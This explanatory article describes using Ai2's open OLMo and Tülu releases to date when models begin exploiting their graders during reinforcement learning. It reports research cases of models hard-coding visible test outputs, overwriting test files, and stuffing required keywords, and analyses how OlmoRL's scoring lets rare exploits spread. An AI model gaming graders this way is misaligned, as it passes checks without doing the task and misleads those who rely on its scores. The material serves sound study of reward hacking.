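# Using Ai2's open OLMo and Tülu training pipelines to find when language models start exploiting their graders

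## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and what counts as exploiting the grader

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on the probabilities it assigns to the possible next ones. Developers turn such a program into an assistant or a problem-solver in several stages, and many now use reinforcement learning on checkable tasks for the last stage. The model writes answers to sums or coding problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But the score is only a proxy for success at the task, so if an answer can score highly without completing the task, training can push the model towards answers like it.

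The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes two families of language models, OLMo and Tülu. It also publishes the data, code and scoring programs behind them, and copies of the models saved between stages of training. Outsiders can use these to investigate when in training a behavior started, which they cannot do for most other models.

### One sum, four stages

Take a school problem. A baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 70 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 26.

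In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the main phase. Training makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to reduce its prediction errors. The result is a base model. Given the baker problem, a base model may well produce 26, since the web contains many worked sums. It may equally continue with a second problem about a greengrocer, because a page of exercises usually contains several problems.

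Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Here the example might read "12 × 8 = 96, and 96 − 70 = 26. The answer is 26", and training makes the model more likely to produce those words after that question. The examples often come from other models. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ai2 took long worked solutions from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The model can learn bad habits from the examples as well as good ones.

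Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers. One answer to the baker problem reaches 26, while another miscalculates 12 × 8 as 86 and ends at 16. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Much of the benefit seems to come from the contrast between the two. Ettinger and colleagues found that imitating more answers from the model Qwen 3 32B made their own model worse, while training it to prefer those answers over a much smaller model's made it better.

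In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts at a problem instead of copying a supplied answer. Suppose it writes eight attempts at the baker problem. A program extracts the last number from each attempt and compares it with 26. If five match, those five are rewarded and the other three get nothing, and the update makes answers like the five more likely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named the method and used this check on a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check the working, so an attempt that multiplies wrongly but still ends in "26" gets the full reward.

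The grader is whatever assigns a number to the model's answer, and that number is the reward. A grader can be a verifier, which is a program that checks the answer, or a judge, which is a second language model that rates it. Olmo 3's training uses verifiers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, and a judge for general chat. A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. The base model and the models produced by SFT, DPO and RLVR are all checkpoints, and developers usually save others along the way.

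### An exploit and its look-alikes

An exploit is an answer, or a way of answering, that earns reward without doing the task the designers meant the grader to check. This definition can be hard to apply to particular answers.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the two largest distinct values, largest first. The model can see three tests. One checks that the input 4, 9, 7 returns 9, 7, and the other two are similar. The grader runs these three tests and gives a reward if all of them pass. Researchers also keep a larger set of hidden tests to use as a strict check, meaning a second test of the same answers that is harder to exploit. The model submits four programs.

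| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Does the task? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the three visible inputs and returns the expected outputs | Pass | Fail | No | Exploit |
| Sorts the list and takes the top two, forgetting that values can repeat | Pass | Fail | Not always | Honest mistake |
| Correct, though the model's working was muddled and the last line was a stab in the dark | Pass | Pass | Yes | Lucky guess |
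| Correct, but returns a Python tuple where the tests compare against a list | Fail | Fail | Yes | Correct answer wrongly rejected |

The lookup table and the buggy sort get identical scores from both sets of tests. Read literally, the definition above would cover both, since both programs collect reward for a task they have not done. But the buggy sort passes because it works for most lists, while the lookup table passes only because it contains the tests. The model doesn't have to intend any of this. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward hacking, the usual name for exploiting a grader, needs a loophole and enough training pressure, but no hidden agenda.

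To count exploits, Khalifa and colleagues have another language model read the programs and flag only those that copy values from the visible tests or return fixed outputs. A program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones doesn't count as an exploit on that basis alone. The model's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with those of human readers, so some error remains.

The simpler count can be far off. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models against a widely used set of weak tests, about three per task, and then examined all 2,821 programs from one model that were rewarded but failed a far larger test set. Only about half had verified bugs. Many of the others failed because of faults in the tests, so a strict check makes mistakes too. The wrong programs mostly looked like honest attempts. Base models already wrote the same ones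 before training, and 400 steps of training did not make them more common. A grader that rewards wrong programs is faulty, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that running only visible tests invites this fault. But a grader can reward a bug without teaching the model to look for such rewards.

Whether rewarding a lucky guess is a grader error depends on what the designers wanted. It is not an error if they wanted only a correct program, but it is if they wanted sound reasoning. In that second case, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader mistakes, classes the answer as a false positive, meaning a response the grader rewards but should not have. Guesses are a bigger problem when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no questions. They are also unreliable, since a guess that works once can fail the next time, whereas the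 lookup table works whenever the same tests come up.

Correct answers that a grader rejects are called false negatives, and they are common in mathematics. A grader that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based graders and found that they rejected 14% of correct responses on average, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours", but almost never accepted a wrong one. *TinyV* (2025) reports a grader rejecting "f(x) = 2 x" because of its spaces. A model may well adapt to such quirks. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to put their final answer in the box the grader searches for. These models have learned something about the grader, but this isn't an exploit because they still solve the problem.

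A loophole in a grader also has no effect until the model produces an answer that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic tasks, in which the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a clean grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it.

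### Three claims that need different evidence

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others use it for any gaming of an evaluation, including after training. Discussions of motive also get mixed in, so it helps to keep these claims separate.

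The narrowest claim is that a model exploits the grader it trains against. The evidence is that the training reward rises while the score from a strict check on the same answers stalls or drops. Khalifa and colleagues made this easy to see with an arithmetic puzzle that comes with a solution file and a test file, both of which the model can rewrite. An answer counts as an exploit if the tests pass but the arithmetic is wrong. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to exploit the grader and the other six got better at the puzzle.

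Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether models carry the exploit to new tasks. They trained several models on example solutions, a few of which cheated, and then with reinforcement learning on the puzzle, before trying them on HumanEval, an ordinary set of coding problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of exploits among programs that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. The models had mostly overwritten the test file on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they hard-coded the expected outputs. The researchers take this to mean that the models had picked up a general disposition to exploit, which seems a fair reading, though it relies on the language-model labels described above.

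Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reasoning training, in settings the training had not covered, and found more gaming after training in every pair. They could not tell whether the models had gamed their graders during training or had generalized from good reasoning. Gaming on new tasks is therefore not enough to show that a model gamed its grader during training.

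The strongest claim is that a model pursues reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that has earned reward for writing lookup tables may keep writing them out of something like habit, without representing reward at all. Conversely, a reward-seeking model with a flawless grader would do every task properly and exploit nothing. Counting exploits therefore can't show whether a model seeks reward, so the paper instead changes what a model believes about its grader and tests whether its behaviour changes to match.

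### Why the finished model is not enough

If a finished model writes lookup tables, it may have learned to do so from its pretraining text, from another model's answers during SFT, or by discovering them during reinforcement learning. The finished weights don't show which.

In Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and eventually cheated about 60% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat until the researchers first trained it on about 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised its cheating rate to 96%. Someone who saw only the final models would find that both cheated, and might well blame reinforcement learning for both. Zhang's result calls for similar caution because the wrong programs appeared at their long-run rate from the start.

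Saved checkpoints let researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, including Olmo 3 Think 32B after SFT and in its final form. The final model gamed its tasks 32% more often in relative terms, the smallest rise of the four pairs. But both DPO and reinforcement learning took place between those two checkpoints, so the rise could have come from either, and the researchers leave open whether such rates jump at some point or climb smoothly. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following (2026)* compares Olmo 3 checkpoints from after DPO and after RLVR on a test of instruction following, which narrows the period in which any change could have occurred to the RLVR stage.

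Saved checkpoints can show when a model starts exploiting its grader, but not why. To find the cause, someone has to rerun the training with one thing changed. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using Olmo 3's reinforcement learning pipeline and puzzles that ask for a rule explaining why some trains go east and others west. A weak grader checks only that each train gets the right label, so a model can list each train's label instead of finding a rule. The researchers trained two copies of the same base model, changing only the grader. With the weak grader, a gap between the reward and a stricter score opened partway through training and kept widening. When the stricter score was the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

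How much of this an outsider can do depends on what the developer has published. An open-weights release lets anyone download the finished model, prompt it and train it further, but it doesn't include the training data and usually omits intermediate checkpoints. A fully open release, such as Olmo 3, adds these and the training code. Ettinger and colleagues call the whole sequence the model flow. Tülu 3 is a mixed case because Ai2 published its own training stages but started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which has open weights and undisclosed pretraining data. Outsiders can study closed models this way only if the developer invites them. Højmark and colleagues could study intermediate checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 because OpenAI staff were among them.

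Missing pretraining data makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning taught a model. Gupta and Joshi recount a case in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, and its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the benchmark before, since it could reproduce the rest of more than half the problems when given the first 60% of each. Other researchers dispute that this accounts for the gain, and nobody can check the pretraining data because it is undisclosed. Olmo 3's pretraining data is public, so researchers can search it for the benchmark's questions, or for programs that hard-code their tests, before crediting reinforcement learning with a new skill or exploit.

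## What Ai2 has released, stage by stage, and what is missing

Since November 2024, Ai2 has published most of what an outsider needs to find out when a model began exploiting its grader, though some releases are more complete than others. The models and datasets are on Hugging Face, and the training code is on GitHub.

Ettinger and colleagues list everything released with Olmo 3. Ai2's model page *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* has a chart of which model came from which stage. The table below combines the two and adds the earlier families. A size of 7B means seven billion weights.

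| Release | Sizes | Base model | Models from later stages | Data, code and logs | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (November 2024) | 8B, 70B; 405B from January 2025 | Meta's Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RL | Data for SFT, DPO and RL; training and grader code | Llama 3.1 Community License |
| OLMo 2 (November 2024 to spring 2025) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RL | Data for every stage, including pretraining; training and grader code; logs | Apache 2.0 |
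| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | Think 7B and 32B; Instruct 7B | Ai2's own | SFT, DPO, RL | Dolma 3 (pretraining) and Dolci (SFT, DPO, RL); training and grader code; logs | Apache 2.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 (December 2025) | Think 32B; Instruct 32B | Olmo 3 32B | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RL. Think: a longer RL run from the Olmo 3 SFT and DPO models | As for Olmo 3 | Apache 2.0 |
| RL-Zero (November and December 2025) | 7B | Olmo 3 7B | RL only, in five versions: math, code, instruction following, general chat and a mix. Olmo 3.1 has new math and code versions | Dolci RL-Zero; training and grader code; logs | Apache 2.0 |

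The Think models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Some Hugging Face pages still list the Olmo 3 logs as "coming soon", but Ettinger and colleagues link to the logs.

Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are of little use for studying exploits like the lookup table. Ai2 added code and general chat to the reinforcement learning stage only with Olmo 3, so the earlier models were never rewarded for passing programming tests. They are still useful for mathematics. The smallest OLMo 2 model also takes little compute to experiment on, and The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model* (2025) reports that Ai2 released separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of it. According to Ai2's *OLMo 2*, the largest model was pretrained on up to 6 trillion tokens and then trained with Tülu 3.1, an updated Tülu recipe.

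Ai2 has published the reinforcement learning questions for Olmo 3. The set for the Think models has 104,869 questions, with about 30,000 each for mathematics and following precise instructions, 23,000 for programming and 21,000 for general chat. The Instruct set has 171,950 questions and is mostly easier. RL-Zero has its own set of about 13,300 math problems, from which Ettinger and colleagues removed any that overlapped with the pretraining data.

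RL-Zero is probably the simplest place to look for an exploit that reinforcement learning created, because there were no SFT or DPO examples for the model to copy it from. However, the base model had already seen instructions and worked reasoning, which Ai2 included in the last part of its training to prepare it for the later stages.

### Where the stages overlap

The stages were less sequential than they appear in the table. Ai2 started SFT for the Instruct models from the Think SFT model because it found that this improved the result. An Instruct model that games its grader could therefore have learned to do so from reasoning examples that are not in its own SFT data. The SFT version of Think 32B is an average of the weights from two runs with different learning rates (the setting that controls how much each training step changes the weights). Neither run passed through those averaged weights,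 so anyone looking for when SFT introduced a behavior would have to examine the two runs separately.

Ai2 also chose which Instruct models to release. The team ran reinforcement learning from two DPO candidates and picked the final checkpoint by its average score, the length of its answers and what Ettinger and colleagues call a "vibe test", an informal check for bad behavior that the benchmarks might miss. This is sensible for a product, but it complicates research on exploits. If a later checkpoint had begun to cheat obviously, the team might well have passed it over, and the released model would show less cheating than the run that produced it.

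Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, by contrast, may have learned exploits that were too rare to be reinforced in the original Olmo 3 Think 32B, because it was trained for much longer. The original model's reinforcement learning took about five days. Ettinger and colleagues then resumed the run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, taking the model through the same questions several more times. Since both models come from one run, differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between, say, Olmo 3 and OLMo 2.

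Anyone rerunning a stage should take the dataset names from Ettinger and colleagues, not the Hugging Face pages. The page for Think 32B names the 7B datasets, although separate 32B versions exist and, according to Ai2's file collection *olmo 3 post training*, the 32B SFT data had slightly more filtering. The page for the Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero math model lists the math dataset in its table but the code dataset further down. These errors are small, but a researcher who used the wrong dataset would change the training data as well as the one thing they meant to change.

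### Checkpoints within the reinforcement learning stage

Saved checkpoints can only show that a model started exploiting its grader between one checkpoint and the next. Suppose a model almost never does so at step 300, where a step is one update of the weights, but often does at the next saved checkpoint, step 400. The change could have happened anywhere in those hundred steps.

Ai2 has released checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage for at least some of the Olmo 3 models. *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B Think* explains how to load one. Each checkpoint is a branch (a separate version of the files under the same model name) with a name like `step_300`. Adding `revision="step_300"` to the usual loading command loads the model from that step. Without it, the command loads the main branch, which holds the released model.

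The card doesn't give the spacing between checkpoints, but the step numbers in the branch names show it, and `list_repo_refs` returns all of those names. Checking the spacing is worthwhile before designing a study, for the 7B Think and Instruct models as well, because it limits how precisely anyone can date the onset of grader exploitation without new training.

Ai2 has also released intermediate checkpoints of the RL-Zero models for each kind of task. The runs had different lengths. The main branch has the model from step 3000 for *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code*, step 2000 for *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math*, and step 800 for *Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math*.

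A change in the training setup may explain that last number, which is odd given that Ai2 describes the 3.1 runs as longer and more stable than the originals. The 3.1 runs allowed answers of up to 16,000 tokens instead of 12,000, and they stopped leaving out answers that hit the limit. Step 800 in one run may therefore represent a different amount of training from step 800 in another. When comparing onsets across runs, it would be safer to count the answers the model had been trained on, or the computing time, instead of steps.

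Researchers outside Ai2 have made a more regular series of checkpoints from OLMo 2. Their collection, *Math Models*, starts from the 1B model at 15 points in its pretraining. From each point, they finished the base model's training, ran SFT on worked mathematics and then ran reinforcement learning, saving the model every 100 steps up to step 3000 (30 checkpoints). The series covers only mathematics, and a 1B model may be too weak to find some exploits. But unlike Ai2's own checkpoints, it can be used to test whether a model with more pretraining starts exploiting the same grader earlier or later.

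If the checkpoints are too far apart, a researcher can start a new run from the last clean one and save more often. This is slow for large models. Ettinger and colleagues report that a step took about 1,000 seconds in one of their main runs, so a hundred steps would take more than a day on similar hardware. A more basic problem is that the new run won't reproduce the old one.

### What an exact rerun would need

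Ai2's releases allow a statistical rerun of the reinforcement learning stage, but not an exact one. A statistical rerun uses the same recipe, data and grader, but its details can differ, including the step at which an exploit starts to spread. In an exact rerun, the model would write the same answers and have the same weights at every step as in the original run.

The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, describes Olmo's code as well commented and its datasheets as well documented. The materials still missing for an exact rerun are mostly by-products of training, which few people would think to publish.

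One missing piece is the optimizer state, a running record of recent adjustments to each weight that the training program uses to calculate the next adjustment. The files Ai2 posted for the RL-Zero code model contain the weights, settings and tokenizer, but not this record. Someone who continues training from that checkpoint has to start the record from scratch, so even the first update will differ a little from the one Ai2's own run would have made.

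The answers that the models wrote during training are also missing, along with the judge's scores for them. Ettinger and colleagues publish curves of average reward for each kind of task, but these don't show which answers earned the reward. Researchers can partly make up for this by loading a checkpoint, asking it the training questions again and running the grader on the new answers. This gives a good estimate of how common an exploit was at that step, but it is much less useful for finding the first few exploits that training reinforced. If a model cheated once in 10,000 answers, a fresh sample of 1,000 will probably contain no cheating, while the original answers and scores would show exactly when it cheated and what reward it got.

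Even with all of these files, the run would be hard to repeat because much of it depends on timing. In Ai2's setup, many copies of the model write answers while another part of the system updates the weights. The copies switch to the new weights as soon as they arrive, even partway through an answer. A single answer can therefore come from two versions of the model, and the point where the switch happens depends on how fast the machines are running. Fixing the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, would not remove this variation.

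Small differences can then grow. Some of the runs replace questions on which every attempt gets the same reward, since the model learns nothing from them. If one attempt gets a different reward, the model may then train on different questions.

The graders can also add some variation. Ai2 ran the programming tests on Amazon's cloud service, and some of the tests are meant to fail programs that run too slowly, so a program close to the time limit might pass once and fail the next time. For the judge, Ai2 used Qwen3 32B, an open-weights model, with its reasoning switched off, and published the judge's instructions. This makes the judge easier to reproduce than a commercial model, which the company could retire at any time.

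The current reinforcement learning code is not the version that trained the released Olmo 3 Think 7B. Ettinger and colleagues trained that model with an early version, which took about 15 days. They later repeated the run with a newer version that handled updates differently, and got similar performance in six days.

The same episode is the best evidence that statistical reruns work, because Ai2 changed the system substantially and still got a model of about the same quality. But "similar performance" refers to benchmark scores, and two runs with equal scores could differ in how often they exploit the grader or when they start. One repeat is not enough to tell how much the onset of an exploit varies between runs.

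That variation determines how many runs an experiment needs. Suppose a researcher starts three runs from the same checkpoint with nothing changed, and they begin exploiting the grader at steps 400, 650 and 900. A fourth run with a stricter grader begins at step 800. The fourth run alone is almost no evidence of the stricter grader's effect, because 800 is well within the range of the other three. With statistical reruns, the researcher therefore needs several runs with each grader. One run with the stricter grader would be enough if reruns were exact, because any difference from the original would have to come from the change.

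SFT is much easier to repeat because the model doesn't write its own answers, so the order of the data fixes what it sees. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* is an outside rerun of the first 100 SFT steps of Olmo 3 Think 32B, made to find when the model starts to write that it may be under test. It uses Ai2's prepared data in Ai2's order, with checkpoints at the start and every 25 steps after that. The same method would work for exploits that come from SFT examples, with much less doubt about whether the rerun matches the original.

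### Releases since Olmo 3.1

Most of Ai2's later models stop before reinforcement learning. In March, Ai2 (2026) released the base, SFT and DPO versions of a model with a new hybrid architecture, along with intermediate checkpoints. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five small hybrid models ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. They share one design and training recipe, and come with code, logs and checkpoints from throughout training. Olmicro has no reinforcement learning stage, so researchers can't use it as released to find when a model starts exploiting a grader. Outsiders could add that stage, and the shared recipe would let them vary model size while keeping nearly everything else the same.

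DR Tulu 2, released on December 1, was trained with reinforcement learning. It is a 4B research agent that answers questions by searching for documents and reading them over many rounds. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* lists the weights, the training system and the simulated search environments among its releases, but no checkpoints from within training. The environments may be the most valuable part for reruns. Agents like this usually train on the live web, where pages and search results change from month to month. DR Tulu 2 trained on a stored collection of documents, so a second run can search the same material. This is also far cheaper. In Ai2's experiments, search fees came to $17.52, compared with $4,548 on the live web. An agent that can make up to 150 searches and other tool calls per question also has more ways to satisfy its grading criteria without doing the research than a model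 that only solves math problems, though that remains to be tested.

Ai2 also announced Olmo-core 3 in October 2026, a redesign of its training code for large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. When Olmo 3 came out, Olmo-core handled pretraining and SFT, and a separate program, Open Instruct, handled reinforcement learning.

Ai2's steady releases up to December 2026 suggest that its open-model work is still active, but it may not release another Olmo with checkpoints from the reinforcement learning stage. The Apache license lets anyone keep and share copies of the existing Olmo models, so research on them could continue even if Ai2 stopped hosting them.

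## How the reinforcement learning stage scores answers and updates the model

OlmoRL, Ai2's reinforcement learning system for Olmo 3, repeats the same training step hundreds or thousands of times. The details of that step affect how easily a model can learn to exploit its grader.

### One training step

Each step of the Olmo 3 Think 7B run used 64 questions, and the model wrote a group of eight answers to each, for a total of 512. Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, so writing them takes far longer than updating the weights. In one of the main runs, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which the update took 125.

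OlmoRL samples at a temperature of 1.0, which means it draws each token with the probability the model gives it. An answer with a 1-in-10,000 chance therefore appears about once in 10,000 attempts. Ai2's benchmark tests use a temperature of 0.6 and exclude the least likely tokens, so they would tend to miss rare answers that training can find.

A grader then gives each answer a reward $R_i$, usually 0 or 1. The system subtracts the group's average reward, and the difference is the answer's advantage:

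$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A successful answer has a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group succeed. If one of eight answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.125, so the successful answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the others has −0.125. If five of the eight succeed, each successful answer has an advantage of only 0.375.

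If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. OlmoRL discards such groups and keeps drawing questions until it has a full batch of groups with mixed rewards. Ai2 calls this active sampling.

Suppose a programming problem is too hard for the model, and its only tests are the two worked examples in the problem statement. As long as every attempt fails, OlmoRL discards the group. Then one attempt passes by simply returning the two expected outputs. This exploit gives the group mixed rewards, so OlmoRL keeps it in the batch. The exploit gets an advantage of 0.875, while the seven honest attempts get −0.125 each, even if some were nearly right.

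Ai2's filtering could leave in questions that the model can answer for credit only by exploiting the grader. Before training the 7B model, Ai2 had the DPO checkpoint answer each question eight times and removed the easy questions, which it got right more than 62.5% of the time. Ai2 also cut back some kinds of math puzzle that the model found especially hard, but it describes no general rule for removing questions the model never got right. Some of those questions may have a wrong answer key or broken tests.

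### The objective

For one group of answers, the update adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase this quantity:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i}|y_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min(w_{i,t},\rho)\,\min\big(r_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)$$

Here $G$ is the group size (8), $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer, $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens, and $t$ counts through those tokens.

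The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the adjusted weights divided by its probability before the update. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio raises the objective. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, because the grader scores only the whole answer. If a model writes a page of sensible analysis and then a lookup table that passes the tests, the update reinforces both.

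Clipping limits how much one batch can change a token's probability. With Ai2's settings, training stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it reaches 1.272 times its old value, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a bad answer once it falls to 0.8 times its old value. The upper limit is looser so that the probability of unlikely tokens can rise further. Clipping matters mainly when a system makes several updates from one batch. Ai2 split each batch into four for the Instruct model but not for the Think or RL-Zero models, where the low learning rate probably did more than clipping to keep the updates small.

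The program that generates the answers and the program that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The weight $w_{i,t}$ corrects for this mismatch. It is the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, capped at $\rho$ so that one token with a very large ratio can't dominate the update. The 32B Think and RL-Zero runs used a cap of 2, while the 7B Think and Instruct runs didn't use this correction.

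The fraction at the front averages over tokens (in practice, all the tokens in the batch) rather than over answers, so a long answer has more total influence than a short one. In a batch of 512 answers averaging 10,000 tokens each, a 2,000-token exploit makes up about 0.04% of the batch's tokens.

OlmoRL builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That would turn 0.875 into about 2.65 in the group with one success, and 0.5 into 1 in an evenly split group. Ai2 removed the division because it gives too much weight to very hard or very easy questions. These include hard questions on which an exploit might be the only success.

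Leaving out the division by the standard deviation matters more when rewards can be fractions. Suppose a program that always prints 0 passes one test in ten and earns 0.1, while the other seven attempts earn nothing. Its advantage in OlmoRL is 0.0875. Dividing by the standard deviation would raise that to 2.65, the same advantage a program would get if it passed every test and the other seven earned nothing.

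Ai2 also removed the KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that entered reinforcement learning. The penalty lowers the reward for answers the reference model would almost never write, so it slows the spread of rare exploits.

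However, the penalty can be small compared with the reward. Suppose an answer's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. The penalty on that answer is the natural logarithm of the 5,000-fold increase, about 8.5, times a weight that the developers choose. With a weight of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.43. That hardly matters against a reward of 10 for success, as in Tülu 3, though it matters more against a reward of 1. Ettinger and colleagues say that dropping the penalty did not cause over-optimization or instability. They still logged the divergence, which grew gradually over the 7B Think run.

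### How Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 differed

Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Lambert and colleagues started from the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores answers with a reward model trained to predict which ones people prefer. They replaced that score with the result of a checking program and kept the KL penalty.

PPO uses a separate value model to predict how much reward an answer will earn, rather than comparing answers within a group. The advantage is roughly the actual reward minus the prediction, so an exploit can stand out without seven failures beside it. If the value model predicts 0.5 on a hard problem and an exploit earns 10, the advantage is about 9.5 before the system rescales it. Failures on that problem also have a small effect, because each one earns slightly less than predicted.

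According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2 trained the 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models with a value model and the 1B and 32B models with GRPO. The 13B model went through three successive reinforcement learning runs. The first mixed school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and instructions with checkable constraints. After that run, the model's math scores were lower than those of an earlier development model, so Ai2 added a run on GSM8K alone and then one on MATH alone, restarting the value model each time. Researchers trying to find when an exploit began in the 13B model therefore need to check which of the three runs it started in.

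### How long a rare exploit waits

Training can't reinforce an exploit until the model writes it. If the model does so once in 10,000 answers, a step with 512 answers has about a 5% chance of including the exploit, so the average wait is about 20 steps. Ai2's batch sizes varied, so the wait would vary too.

| Run | Questions per step | Answers per step | Steps in the run | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
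| RL-Zero 7B | 32 | 256 | 2,000 | About 40 steps |
| Instruct 7B | 64 | 512 | 450 | About 20 steps |
| Think 7B | 64 | 512 | 1,400 | About 20 steps |
| Think 32B | 128 | 1,024 | 750 | About 10 steps |

Luck strongly affects when a run first produces the exploit. At 512 answers per step, about half of all runs would produce it within 14 steps, but one in twenty would still not have produced it after 58. Two otherwise identical runs could therefore start to exploit a grader dozens of steps apart. For much rarer exploits, luck also determines whether they appear at all. The Think 7B run trained on about 717,000 answers, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per answer had about a 50% chance of appearing during the run.

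The table counts only the answers in each batch, but with active sampling the model also writes answers that OlmoRL discards. If the 32B run discarded half its groups, the model would write 2,048 answers per step and the wait would fall to about five steps. But an exploit sometimes appears without having any effect. On an easy question, the other seven answers may also earn full reward, and OlmoRL then discards the group.

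A single appearance of an exploit is also unlikely to change the model much, so the exploit has to earn reward repeatedly. The Think 7B run used about 90,000 questions from a set of about 105,000, so few can have come up more than once or twice. A trick that works on only one question would have had little chance to become common, unlike a habit that works on many. RL-Zero went through its 13,314 math questions nearly five times, which gave such tricks more chances to earn reward.

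### The five graders

Dolci-Think-RL, the question set for the Think models, covers four kinds of task. Ai2 chose its sources partly by training on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps and checking how benchmark scores changed. This would tend to weed out datasets on which the reward rose without wider benefit. Ai2 chose the mix using the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model because it lacked the time and computing power to repeat the work.

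OlmoRL uses five graders for these tasks, since it has two ways of judging chat. Each can pass some bad answers.

| Grader | Questions | How it scores | A bad answer that could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | Compares the final answer with the answer key; 1 or 0 | The right number from invalid working |
| Code tests | 23,110 | Runs the program on tests; either the share passed, or 1 only if all pass | A program that fails only on cases the tests omit |
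| Instruction constraints | 30,186 | Checks each constraint with a small program; 1 only if all hold | The required keywords with nothing useful around them |
| Judge with a reference answer | 21,387 for both judges | A language model compares the answer with the reference; 0 to 1 | An empty phrase that sounds like the start of an argument |
| Judge without a reference answer | See above | A language model rates the answer's quality; 0 to 1 | A confident, well-written answer with invented facts |

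The math grader cleans up the final answer and uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to check whether it equals the one in the answer key. Graders like this rarely accept wrong answers, but Gupta and Joshi describe a setup that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, so 20,001 would count as correct when the answer was 20,000. A model trained with such a grader could learn to be imprecise with large numbers.

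The constraint grader checks up to five constraints per question and nothing else. Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord that mentions "deposit" twice and stays under 100 words. The answer "Deposit deposit" meets both constraints. Lambert and colleagues show answers from Tülu 3's training that consist of little more than the required keywords. Olmo 3's training also includes chat questions, and Ettinger and colleagues think the judge's scores help keep its answers well formed.

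#### How Ai2 made the code tests

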